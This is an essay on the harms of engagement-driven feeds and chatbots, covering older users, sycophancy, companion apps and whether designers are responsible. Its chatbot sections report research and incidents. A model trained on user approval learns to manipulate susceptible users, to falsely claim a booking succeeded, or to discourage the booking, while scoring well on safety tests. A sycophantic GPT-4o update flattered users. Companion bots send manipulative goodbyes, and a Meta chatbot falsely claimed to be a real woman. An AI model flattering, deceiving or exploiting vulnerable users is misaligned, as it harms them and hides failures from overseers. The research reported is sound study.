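Andrew Guess and colleagues found that during the 2016 US election, older Facebook users shared far more articles from fake news sites than younger ones, but only about 11% of over-65s shared any, compared with 3% of people aged 18 to 29. Sharing was even more concentrated on Twitter in 2020, when Sahar Baribi-Bartov and colleagues (2024) traced 80% of the fake news shared by a large panel of American voters to 0.3% of its members, whose average age was 58.

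Two common explanations are that older people have less experience of the internet and that their judgment has declined with age. Mubashir Sultan and colleagues (2024) combined 31 American experiments with 11,561 participants and found that older participants were better at telling true headlines from false ones, and more inclined to suspect that a headline was false. This is evidence against general decline as the main cause, since decline should make older people worse at the task.

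Inexperience fits the evidence better than dementia does. Kim reports that many older Koreans who own smartphones still ask younger relatives to book train tickets for them. Training also seems to help. Ryan Moore and Jeff Hancock (2022) found that older Americans judged 64% of news items correctly before a short online course and 85% after it, while a comparison group hardly improved. People chose whether to take the course, so those who did may have been unusually keen to learn. Even so, the improvement suggests inexperience, because a short course can teach people to check sources but can't reverse dementia.

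Cognitive decline probably matters more for a minority of older people, and online experiments are likely to miss them. Patricia Boyle and colleagues (2019) followed 935 older people without dementia for about six years. Those who were less wary of scams at the start were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. This suggests that judgment about whom to trust can deteriorate before other symptoms are obvious. If so, people with early dementia will not become harder to deceive, even if the average older user does as more experienced generations reach old age.

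AI-generated content may reduce the value of experience as well. Someone who has learned to look for misspelt words and six-fingered hands can still be fooled by a video that has neither. Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein (2024) studied 120 Facebook pages that each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. They found that Facebook showed such images to people who did not follow the pages, and that many commenters seemed not to realise the images were artificial. They did not establish the commenters' ages.

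Reporters have since described older people with feeds like this. *The Adult Children Cleaning Up Their Parents' Feeds* (Heer, 2026) discusses a *New York* magazine article by Jessica Lucas about AI-generated videos that prey on older people. Heer adds that he often sees advertisements in which AI-generated pensioners praise cheap life insurance. In WNYC's *The Seniors Addicted To Their Screens*, Lucas talks about adults trying to clean up their parents' feeds. These accounts show that the problem exists, but not that older people see more of this material than anyone else.

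### Company and activity

One of Lucas's interviewees, a 55-year-old writer named Anne, said that her mother, Rosa, who is in her eighties, had given up crosswords, newspapers and books for her phone. Anne often finds her hunched over it on the couch. MATR's *The Phone-Based Retirement Is Here* (2026) describes a man who took his children across the country to see their grandparents and found them distant and absorbed in their phones.

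Both stories come from adult children. Heer thinks it is hard to argue that such heavy users are enjoying themselves, but Rosa might disagree. Worsening eyesight or concentration may also have made books harder for her to read before she turned to the feed. As with the widower who watched concerts, the question is what she would be doing without it.

Older people may often watch short videos in place of television. *Short-form video usage and cognitive function among rural older adults* (Fu, Fei and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,501 people aged 65 and over in northern China about their habits. About 70% of those who regularly watched short videos also watched television, compared with 88% of the others. The short-video users were more likely to play cards or board games and were more physically active. They were also younger, which may explain some of these differences, but the results don't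 suggest that short videos had generally replaced company or exercise.

Some evidence suggests that phone use and exercise compete. In one study, 828 people at Chinese "senior universities", which offer classes to retired people, answered surveys three times. Those who initially enjoyed exercise more had lower phone addiction scores later, and those with higher addiction scores went on to enjoy exercise less. Repeated surveys are better evidence than a single one, but an illness could both reduce someone's enjoyment of exercise and increase their phone use.

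The best evidence on displacement comes from an experiment on adults of all ages. In 2018, Hunt Allcott and other economists paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day on average, and people spent more time with friends and family, but also watching television alone. An older person who has outlived most of her friends, or can no longer drive, might only watch more television.

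### What older people gain

Technology can also help people stay mentally active and in touch with others. Jared Benge and Michael Scullin (2025) combined 57 studies of technology use and cognitive ageing, with 411,430 participants. People who used computers, smartphones or the internet had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment. In studies that followed people over time, users also had a 26% lower rate of decline. The results for social media were inconsistent.

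Healthier people may use more technology. Suppose 200 of 1,000 older people have early cognitive impairment and technology has no effect on the brain. Phones are harder for the impaired people to use, so 55% of them use one, compared with 75% of the others.

| | Impaired | Not impaired | Share impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone users | 110 | 600 | 15% |
| Non-users | 90 | 200 | 31% |

The odds of impairment are 110/600, or 0.18, for users and 90/200, or 0.45, for non-users. The users' odds are therefore 59% lower, almost exactly the difference that Benge and Scullin found, even though phones do not protect anyone in this example.

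Benge and Scullin found that the association remained in studies that adjusted for education, income and health. Studies that follow people over time also help, because they can start with people who are unimpaired. But dementia develops over many years, and someone may stop learning new apps long before a memory test detects a problem.

Fu and colleagues faced the same difficulty. In their sample, short-video users scored 5.5 points higher than non-users on a 30-point cognitive test. The gap shrank to 3.0 points after they adjusted for age, education, income, health and other factors, and unmeasured factors might reduce it further. They argue that selection can't be the whole explanation because the gap was larger among people who did not read or watch television. But selection could also produce this pattern. If someone reads every week, we already know that her mind is working fairly well,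 so we learn little more from her use of a video app. We learn more from it if she doesn't read or watch television.

Scores also varied with how people used the apps. Users who looked for information or social contact scored higher than other users, while those who watched for leisure scored lower on planning and reasoning. This could mean passive viewing harms cognition, or that people with impaired cognition find passive viewing easier.

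Randomised trials avoid this problem. Sara Czaja and colleagues (2018) gave 300 older Americans at risk of isolation either a simple computer system, with email, classes and community information, or a notebook containing similar material. After six months, the computer group was less lonely and felt better supported, though the difference had faded by the end of a year. The trial supports giving older people ways to keep in touch, but it does not show that engagement ranking benefits them, because the system had no feed designed to maximise viewing.

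### Age and vulnerability

A rule that protected everyone over 65 would cover a sharp 80-year-old retired accountant but miss a 62-year-old bus driver with undiagnosed early dementia. If both click on an advertisement for a fake investment scheme, both will start to see more such advertisements. The accountant looks up the company, finds a warning and ignores the rest. The driver may forget the warning his bank gave him, or that he has already sent money.

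A platform that asked users about diagnoses would miss people with undiagnosed dementia, who may already be having trouble managing money. Lauren Nicholas and colleagues (2021) linked the credit and medical records of more than 80,000 older Americans who lived alone. People who developed dementia were more likely to miss payments than those who did not, starting up to six years before their diagnosis.

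An older person's dementia matters more if they use a product that responds to mistakes by offering more chances to make them, or one they can mistake for a person, than if they use only a messaging app that connects them with their family. One cognitively impaired man mistook a Meta chatbot for a person and died after setting out to meet it.

The accountant can become vulnerable too. She has a lifetime's savings, and in the months after her husband's death she might welcome messages from a friendly stranger. Age is still useful for deciding where to look for problems, because dementia is much more common at 80 than at 62. China's rules on recommendation algorithms include duties towards older users. But a company that relied on age alone would treat her as impaired and him as safe. If the app had a setting to turn off personalised advertising, she could find it and decide whether to use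 it, but he would probably need someone to do this for him.

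## Chatbots trained to please their users

When a sixteen-year-old pauses on a clip about a dead dog, a feed can only show her things people have already made, but a chatbot can write to her about her own dog, use its name and bring it up again the next day. Because it composes each reply for one person, it never runs out of material that suits her. Its output is also harder to check. A moderator who takes down a harmful video removes it for everyone, but usually only one person sees each chatbot reply.

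### How a company tunes a chatbot

Chatbots run on large language models, which first learn to predict text. Developers then adjust them by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. Some scores come from paid raters, and some from users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, points out that people may rate a reply highly because agreement feels good, even if the reply is inaccurate or unhelpful in the long term. Training on such ratings can lead to sycophancy, flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of truth or their interests.

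As with a feed's ranking score, much depends on the weights. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is putting his savings into a friend's restaurant. A frank reply scores 0.9 for quality and has a 0.4 chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and has a 0.8 chance. If the chance of a thumbs-up is given a weight of 0.5 and added to the quality score, the frank reply has the higher total, 1.1 to 1.0. If the weight rises to 1, the flattering reply has the higher total, 1.4 to 1.3.

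A company can also aim for engagement directly. Robert Irvine and colleagues (2023) described how the companion app Chai generated several candidate replies, predicted which would best keep the user talking, and sent that one. In live tests, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. Even a company that never trains on engagement can favour it by A/B testing two versions and keeping the one whose users return more often. Memory lets a chatbot refer to what a user said last week, and a persona, such as a girlfriend or an older sister, makes leaving the chatbot feel more like leaving a person.

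### The experiment with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on its users' approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings.

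At first, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use, violence and theft when users wanted it to. When its booking software failed, the chatbot told users that the booking had gone through or tried to talk them out of the trip. It also agreed with users' political views, however extreme.

In a more realistic version of the therapy-style conversations, the researchers made only a minority of users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Background notes described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The same happened when the chatbot was not told that these users were gullible.

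An example with invented approval rates shows why 2% can be enough. Suppose sensible users approve of 90% of good replies and 10% of harmful ones, while gameable users approve of 20% of good replies and 90% of harmful ones.

| What the chatbot does | Average approval with 2% gameable users |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 88.6% |
| Gives everyone harmful encouragement | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the gameable users | 90.0% |

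Targeting adds just 1.4 percentage points, but the ratings include no penalty for it. A ranker can find susceptible viewers in the same way, as the diet video example showed, but a chatbot can also change what it writes for them.

The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored much the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data improved scores on such tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often worked better. In the booking conversations, however, the filter stopped the false claims of success, but the chatbot steered users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

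The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation. It does not show that any company's chatbot behaves this way, or that 2% of real users would reward such replies. The researchers decided how the simulated users would rate replies, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. They found similar harmful behaviour in models of up to 27 billion parameters. Leading commercial models are much larger, and developers train them on many signals besides approval.

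### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

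The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test that tracked ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh these impressions against the good A/B test results, and it decided to launch. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," it wrote. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

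A company has little reason to invent a failure like this, so the account is good evidence that real users' approval can push a popular chatbot towards flattery. It is weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a test that removed only the ratings. OpenAI also did not report that the model singled out susceptible users, as the model in the simulation did. People noticed within days because the flattery was so widespread, and a change that affected only 2% of users might have lasted much longer.

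### What later studies found

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer to testing the simulation's assumption about ratings by examining how real users rated conversations in which a chatbot might distort their beliefs, values or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval fell well below average when users' value judgments or actions appeared to have been distorted, but stayed above average when the distortion concerned their beliefs about reality. A likely reason is that people can regret what they did and mark the chatbot down for it, but don't know when they have come to believe something false. The study supports the idea that some people reward harmful replies, but it did not train a chatbot on their ratings to test the effect.

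*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. The chat logs it studied came from conversations that had gone badly wrong, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary use.

Warning people about flattery may only partly protect them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who draws perfectly logical conclusions from what she reads and knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic. She quickly detects extreme sycophancy and becomes sceptical. But she still generally comes to hold false beliefs more often than she would with a chatbot that makes mistakes unrelated to her opinions.

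### Companion apps and goodbyes

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, and most earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these apps do when a user says goodbye. They ran 200 conversations on each of six apps, with GPT-4o playing a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye.

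On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. Some made the user feel guilty, for example, and others hinted at something she would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced no such replies, so a companion app can avoid them. The audit can't show that the other companies intended the manipulation. A model that has learned from romantic fiction might write clingy goodbyes without being instructed to, and users create the characters on some apps. Chai, whose engineers had published their method for prolonging conversations, had the lowest rate of the five.

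To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned the chatbot's reply to each goodbye.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 | 0.2 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 | 0.9 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
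| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Offers "one more thing" before the user goes | 98 | 3.6 |

The most effective tactic increased the number of messages about fifteenfold, but the baseline was close to zero, and people stayed less than a minute and a half longer. They stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment, and many replied out of politeness. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75% of users repeated that they wanted to leave.

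In another experiment, people read one of these replies and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The arm-grabbing reply scored 74, a neutral goodbye 46, and the "one more thing" reply 43. A company that tested for both longer sessions and retention might drop the crude tactics and keep the "one more thing" reply, which was the most effective. The participants were paid and had no history with the chatbot, so the results don't show how a lonely person would respond to a companion they had talked to for months.

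### Relief from loneliness

Companions can also relieve loneliness. In experiments reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), talking to one helped about as much as talking to another person, while watching YouTube videos did not help. A companion also reduced loneliness over a week. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. This could benefit a housebound widow with nobody to call in the evening.

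An AI companion may still be a poor substitute for a friend. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly assigned person. The comparison was not quite fair, because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

A week is also too short to show whether people who feel better stop looking for company elsewhere. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) cites a three-week study in which sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions. The paper also describes a possible loop in which agreeable replies bring a user back, she confides more, and the chatbot exploits what she discloses, but it cautions that the studies it cites do not establish that the whole loop occurs.

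### Two deaths

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after using Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots often modelled on celebrities and fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in 2024, alleging that its platform was responsible for his death. Other families brought similar suits, some alleging that the chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm. In 2026 the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). No jury therefore decided whether her allegation was true. By the time it agreed to settle, the company had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

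Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and planned to seek a buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes court papers in which the company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". By the company's own account, the lawsuits contributed to its bankruptcy, but the filing does not establish that its chatbots caused any death.

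Thongbue Wongbandue was 76 and lived in New Jersey. His mind had declined after a stroke in 2017, and Facebook had become his main social outlet, according to Longreads. He began a romantic conversation on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) recounts that the chatbot repeatedly assured him it was a real woman, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address. He packed a suitcase and hurried out in the dark to catch a train, but fell on the way and died three days later.

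The transcripts his family gave Reuters show what the chatbot wrote, but not why it wrote this or whether Meta had trained it on users' approval or return visits. RNZ (2025) reported that Meta declined to comment on his death or to explain why it let chatbots claim to be real people. His daughter Julie said, "I understand trying to grab a user's attention," but she called it "insane" for a bot to invite someone to visit. The New Mexico court's later order against Meta includes terms on chatbots.

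### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, eight US states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate suits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also allege that ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. The Associated Press's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) reports that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents or friends.

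OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) predicts that the company will argue in court that ChatGPT's replies are constitutionally protected speech, and that the people harmed were in crisis before they used ChatGPT.

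Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and increase engagement. The company's account of April 2025 supports part of this claim, since OpenAI trained on users' approval and launched an over-agreeable model because users liked it. But in the same account, OpenAI describes the sycophancy as an unintended result that it reversed within days. To prove that the company wanted it, the states would need other evidence, such as internal messages or test results showing that staff knew agreeable replies kept people talking and chose them for that reason.

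## Why designers rather than users are held responsible

A company can be responsible for harm it never intended, much as a builder is responsible for a balcony that collapses. The case for holding designers responsible therefore doesn't depend on finding a message in which a manager asked for addicted teenagers. "Designers" here means the companies and the managers who set their goals, rather than the engineer who runs a particular test. The case has five premises:

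1. Designers choose what a product optimises for, and they could choose something else.
2. They know more about its effects than users can.
3. The design weakens the self-control that users need to protect themselves, especially if they are young or cognitively impaired.
4. Responsibility for preventing a harm should fall on whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost.
5. People owe protection to those who depend on their conduct, and profiting from such people's weakness is exploitation.

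Together, these premises imply that designers bear more responsibility than users for the harm their designs cause. They don't establish which harms the designs cause, so the doubts about causation in earlier sections limit the conclusion's scope.

### The choice of objective

In the New Mexico case, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan testified that developers set the goals of recommendation algorithms. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court, he said Meta could optimise for educational goals, give more weight to safety and well-being, ask users more often what they value, and rely less on implicit signals. He also said Meta could measure value over the long run, having found that it commonly ran very short experiments.

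The first premise requires only that companies can choose what their feeds optimise for, and their own conduct confirms that they can. Facebook changed its main objective in 2018, and X has changed the weights in its ranking score. The testimony does not establish that the alternatives would work well, and a feed that optimised for education might teach people very little.

A company that stops optimising for engagement on its own may lose users to its rivals. Suppose two apps each earn $10 million a month with autoplay. If both dropped it, each would earn $9 million. If only one did, it would earn $6 million and its rival $13 million. Each company earns more by keeping autoplay whatever the other does, so both keep it, even if their managers would rather see it gone.

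The New Mexico judge declined to make Meta alone remove autoplay and infinite scroll, partly because this could damage its business while competitors kept both features. American teenagers have alternatives to Instagram, which 50% of them use daily, compared with 73% for YouTube and 57% for TikTok.

Competition makes a company less blameworthy for keeping a feature it needs to compete, but it doesn't excuse refusing changes that would barely reduce use of its platform. When Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction in its feed ranking to zero, for example, people used the site as much as before. Competition is also a reason to have a rule that binds every company, so a company that cites competition in its defence can't consistently cite it against such a rule.

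### What companies know

A mother whose daughter spends five hours a day on Facebook can't easily find out how unusual this is, but Meta's data show that the top 1% of teenage Facebook users in New Mexico spend 290 minutes a day or more. Several witnesses testified that Meta knew from an internal report about its "addictive-like" features by 2018. According to a 2023 research presentation, the youngest users were the most likely to feel that the app interfered with their lives.

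Meta publishes reports on how much content breaks its rules, but Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, testified that the reports reflect what the company detects, not what users encounter. They were also hard to find in the app, where a user had to open a menu, tap "help" and then tap a button for the community guidelines. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court found that the reports did not adequately inform users of the risks.

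The second premise requires only that the company know more than its users, so Meta cannot refute it just by replying that the evidence is uncertain, as both its researchers and its expert witnesses have said. A company can also have good reason to act on a risk even if the harm will probably not happen. If there is a 30% chance that a feature does $10 million of harm, the expected harm is $3 million, and removing the feature for $1 million is worthwhile.

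Halsall, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Applying the commercial determinants of health framework* that waiting for researchers to settle the effect on whole populations prolongs harm to young people, and that responsibility for safety should move from families to platforms. Their argument is more convincing for blackmail with sexual images than for depression, because only the blackmail has a clear cause.

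Uncertainty is a weaker excuse when a company could have reduced it, as Meta could have after abandoning Project Mercury.

### Weakened self-control

We normally expect adults to protect themselves from products they can see are bad for them. That is less reasonable when the product weakens their ability to do so, as autoplay does by removing the pauses in which they might decide to stop.

The business ethicists Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez (2021) point out that a feed becomes harder for a user to leave as she supplies it with data, whereas a cigarette doesn't adapt to its smoker. They consider this demeaning as well as harmful, because the company uses her own behaviour against her. They also describe how hard it was to leave Facebook at the time. Someone closing an account saw photographs of friends who would "miss" them and had to give a reason for going. Deletion began only after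 30 days, and logging in once during that time cancelled it.

The premise needs amending for people with dementia. The design relies on a capacity they have already lost, and the feed did not cause their memory loss.

Most users cope, and few adults on Instagram show signs of addiction. This is a better reason to leave adults free to watch what they like than to leave a dangerous feature in place. Whether to remove the feature depends on how many people it harms and how badly, just as whether to install a handrail depends on how many people fall and how badly, even if most get down the stairs safely.

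The New Mexico First Judicial District Court applied the "eggshell" rule by analogy to fragile users. Under this rule, someone who injures an unusually fragile person is responsible for the whole injury. Many children in the state have experienced abuse, neglect or violence, and the judge held that this did not excuse Meta for making their problems worse. However, the rule only determines how much harm a wrongdoer must answer for, so it would not make a company culpable if it had taken every reasonable precaution and one very fragile user still came to harm.

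### Preventing harm at the lowest cost

The fourth premise comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. This usually means holding responsible whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, even if someone else's mistake was the immediate cause.

Suppose an app sends notifications after midnight to teenagers in a million families, and the lost sleep does $50 of harm per family. If parents have to stop the notifications, each family spends an hour, worth $20, on the settings, and 60% succeed. If the company turns the notifications off by default, it loses $5 million, and 10% of teenagers turn them back on.

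| Who acts | Cost of prevention | Harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Parents | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| The company | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million |

The company can protect users with the least effort because it can make one change for everyone, but parents can sometimes do better. A father who keeps phones in the kitchen overnight restricts every app at once with almost no effort, while Meta can restrict only its own. He may also notice that his son is exhausted at breakfast.

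Sometimes neither designers nor users are well placed to prevent harm. The New Mexico judge found that Meta had no workable way to verify whether a child is 12 or 13, since few children of that age have identification and federal law restricts collecting their data. He suggested that phone companies or app stores might share what they know, but they were not parties to the case.

Parents also need information to do their part. The judge agreed that parents, teachers and teenagers all have a role in keeping children safe, but noted that Meta's platforms created the need for protection and that the company's poor disclosure made those roles harder to perform. Although a parent can move a phone to the kitchen without knowing anything about ranking, she can't correct a feed of diet videos she has never seen.

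A company can also save money by passing costs on to others. Jonathan Talley, who commands New Mexico's unit for internet crimes against children, testified that police needed a warrant to open about 75% of Meta's reports of suspected abuse because nobody at the company had looked at them. Meta argued that the shortage of police was an independent cause of the exploitation. The judge rejected this argument, holding that Meta could not "outsource the consequences" of problems on its platforms.

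### Dependence and exploitation

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that we have special duties to people whose interests depend heavily on what we do, whether or not we promised them anything. A driver who finds an injured cyclist on an empty road must help because nobody else can. By the same reasoning, a company that selects nearly everything a lonely teenager watches in an evening owes her some care.

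A teenager depends on her parents, school and friends as well as on the platform company, so under Goodin's principle they all have duties to her. The company has a larger share only where it has more control, as it does over the order of her feed.

Bhargava and Velasquez also argue that social media companies exploit users by profiting from their cravings. Following the philosopher Allen Wood, they define wrongful exploitation as using someone's vulnerability for one's own ends in a way that disrespects that person. They note that a recovering gambler can stay away from casinos, but someone trying to give up social media still needs the internet for work or school, and reminders of social media are everywhere online. They add that the benefits of social media don't require its addictive features, so those benefits can't justify the harm.

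The charge fits some cases better than others. Bhargava and Velasquez rely on studies that classify many people as addicted, and such studies can greatly overstate how many have lost control. A company also can't exploit a weakness, in the ordinary sense, if it doesn't know the weakness exists. The charge is stronger once staff have reported the problem and the company keeps profiting from it. Meta's scam advertisements are a clearer case than its feeds, because staff knew that people who clicked on them tended to see more, and the company was paid each time.

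### The risk of paternalism

An essay from the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, warns that state limits on social media and gaming curb people's freedom to make their own choices. It describes excessive use as a symptom of a deeper problem that rules about apps would not solve, namely difficulty in relating to others and finding one's place in the world.

The objection is stronger against some rules than others. An adult loses almost no freedom if an app turns autoplay off by default and lets him turn it back on. A ban on accounts for 15-year-olds takes away much more. Even a milder rule can be too strict for an older teenager. A 17-year-old who is nearly old enough to vote may reasonably resent needing a parent's permission to see like counts.

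For older people, rules based on age can be insulting as well as inaccurate. A company could avoid the insult by vetting advertisers more strictly for everyone, which would also protect younger people with undiagnosed dementia.

Bhargava and Velasquez observe that paternalism, though condescending, at least takes a person's interests into account, whereas a design that uses her data against her treats those interests as irrelevant. Paternalism may therefore be the lesser insult, but that doesn't justify it where a less intrusive safeguard would work.

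### What users owe themselves

Users may have duties as well as designers. The philosophers Aylsworth and Castro argue in *Is There a Duty to Be a Digital Minimalist?* that we are obliged to protect our own autonomy, which at a minimum means the ability to set and pursue our own goals. A "digital minimalist" uses technology deliberately, so that it doesn't conflict with those goals, but doesn't necessarily use it less. The widower who watches concerts for six hours may meet this standard, while a student who wants to write a novel but spends every evening scrolling does not.

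*On the Duty to Be an Attention Ecologist* argues that we have a corresponding duty to others. In *The Duty to Promote Digital Minimalism in Others II*, Aylsworth and Castro (2024) consider whether the law may enforce this duty, and whether it may do so by regulating companies that compete for attention. Their position is compatible with holding designers responsible, because a user's carelessness doesn't excuse a designer who exploits it.

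A duty to protect one's autonomy applies only to someone who has enough autonomy to protect. A ten-year-old can follow a rule about bedtime and can be at fault for lying about her age, but she is still learning to form long-term goals and to notice when a habit conflicts with them. It makes more sense to say that adults have a duty to help her develop autonomy than to say that she has failed in a duty to herself.

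A fifteen-year-old can take some responsibility for how she uses an app. Planning ahead is easier for her than stopping at midnight, so we can reasonably expect her to set a limit in the afternoon, but only if the app offers one that works. Teenage participants in the University of Bristol study found feed controls ineffective. The researchers recommend teaching pupils about algorithms to complement regulation of platform design, not replace it.

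### Why logging off alone may not help

Logging off does not always free a person from the effects of an app she dislikes. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) describes one such situation. A student may dislike Instagram but dislike being the only one without it even more, because her classmates use it to make plans and share news. When she joins, it becomes slightly harder for the next student to stay away.

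Let U be the value to her of using the app while her classmates use it, and N the value of staying off it while they use it. Both are measured against a world where none of them has it. She is trapped if:

N < U < 0

A user may wish an app did not exist but still use it because not using it would leave her even worse off. Compared with a world without the app, U is the value to her of using it, and N is the value to her of not using it while it exists. Economists usually measure an app's value by how much someone would have to be paid to give it up, which is U − N. They normally assume that N is zero, as it is for most products. If U is −$10 and N is −$60, this method values the app at $50 to her, although she would pay $10 for it not to exist.

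To measure this, the researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students about giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Some choices could lead to real payments. The researchers told students that a campus-wide deactivation would go ahead if two-thirds of students at their university signed up. The table gives average values for current users from the later published study, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026).

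| Choice | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted to leave when other students are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave, including themselves | $24 | $6 |

The first and last rows give a rough estimate of N. For TikTok, U is −$24 and U − N is $55, so N is −$79. This means the average user would lose about $79 worth of well-being over four weeks by being left out, compared with a campus where nobody used the app. These figures are averages, and users disagreed a good deal. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid to remove the app from campus, while many others wanted to keep it.

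Among users who wished the platform did not exist, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. The researchers also asked about map apps as a check, and only 5% of respondents would have preferred a world without them, so the results don't simply reflect a general dislike of technology.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Students thought there was only about a 45% chance that the campus-wide Instagram deactivation would happen, although those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less. The TikTok answers are also hard to reconcile, since only 33% of its users said they would prefer a world without it. Perhaps some wanted a month's break from it on campus but did not want it abolished. The study included no children or older people. Some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that encourages groups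 to take time away from social media together.

Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, surveyed 19,923 American users and found that they valued Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X at between $78 and $101 a month each. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because the figures are what people would want to be paid to leave while everyone else stayed. They estimate U − N, so they can't show whether U is positive or negative.

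The trap weakens the reply "just log off" even for people with perfect self-control. A student who keeps using Instagram may be making the best choice available to her, so her continued use does not show that she is glad it exists. The trap also limits how well parents can protect their children. A mother who bans Instagram for her daughter alone may leave her out of her friends' plans. If twenty families agreed on a ban, their children could avoid much of this exclusion.

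Much of the pressure to use a platform comes from friends, but designers are responsible for the part they create. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can increase demand by making life worse for people who stay away. For example, TikTok hides video comments from people without accounts, and X hides full threads from them.

### Gambling machines, cigarettes and cars

Critics often compare feeds with some risky products whose makers society already holds responsible for their design. Slot machines are the closest match in how they hold attention. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll (2012) found that many heavy machine gamblers in Las Vegas played less to win than to keep playing. But gamblers lose money they can count, casinos exclude children, and slot machines don't also carry messages from relatives.

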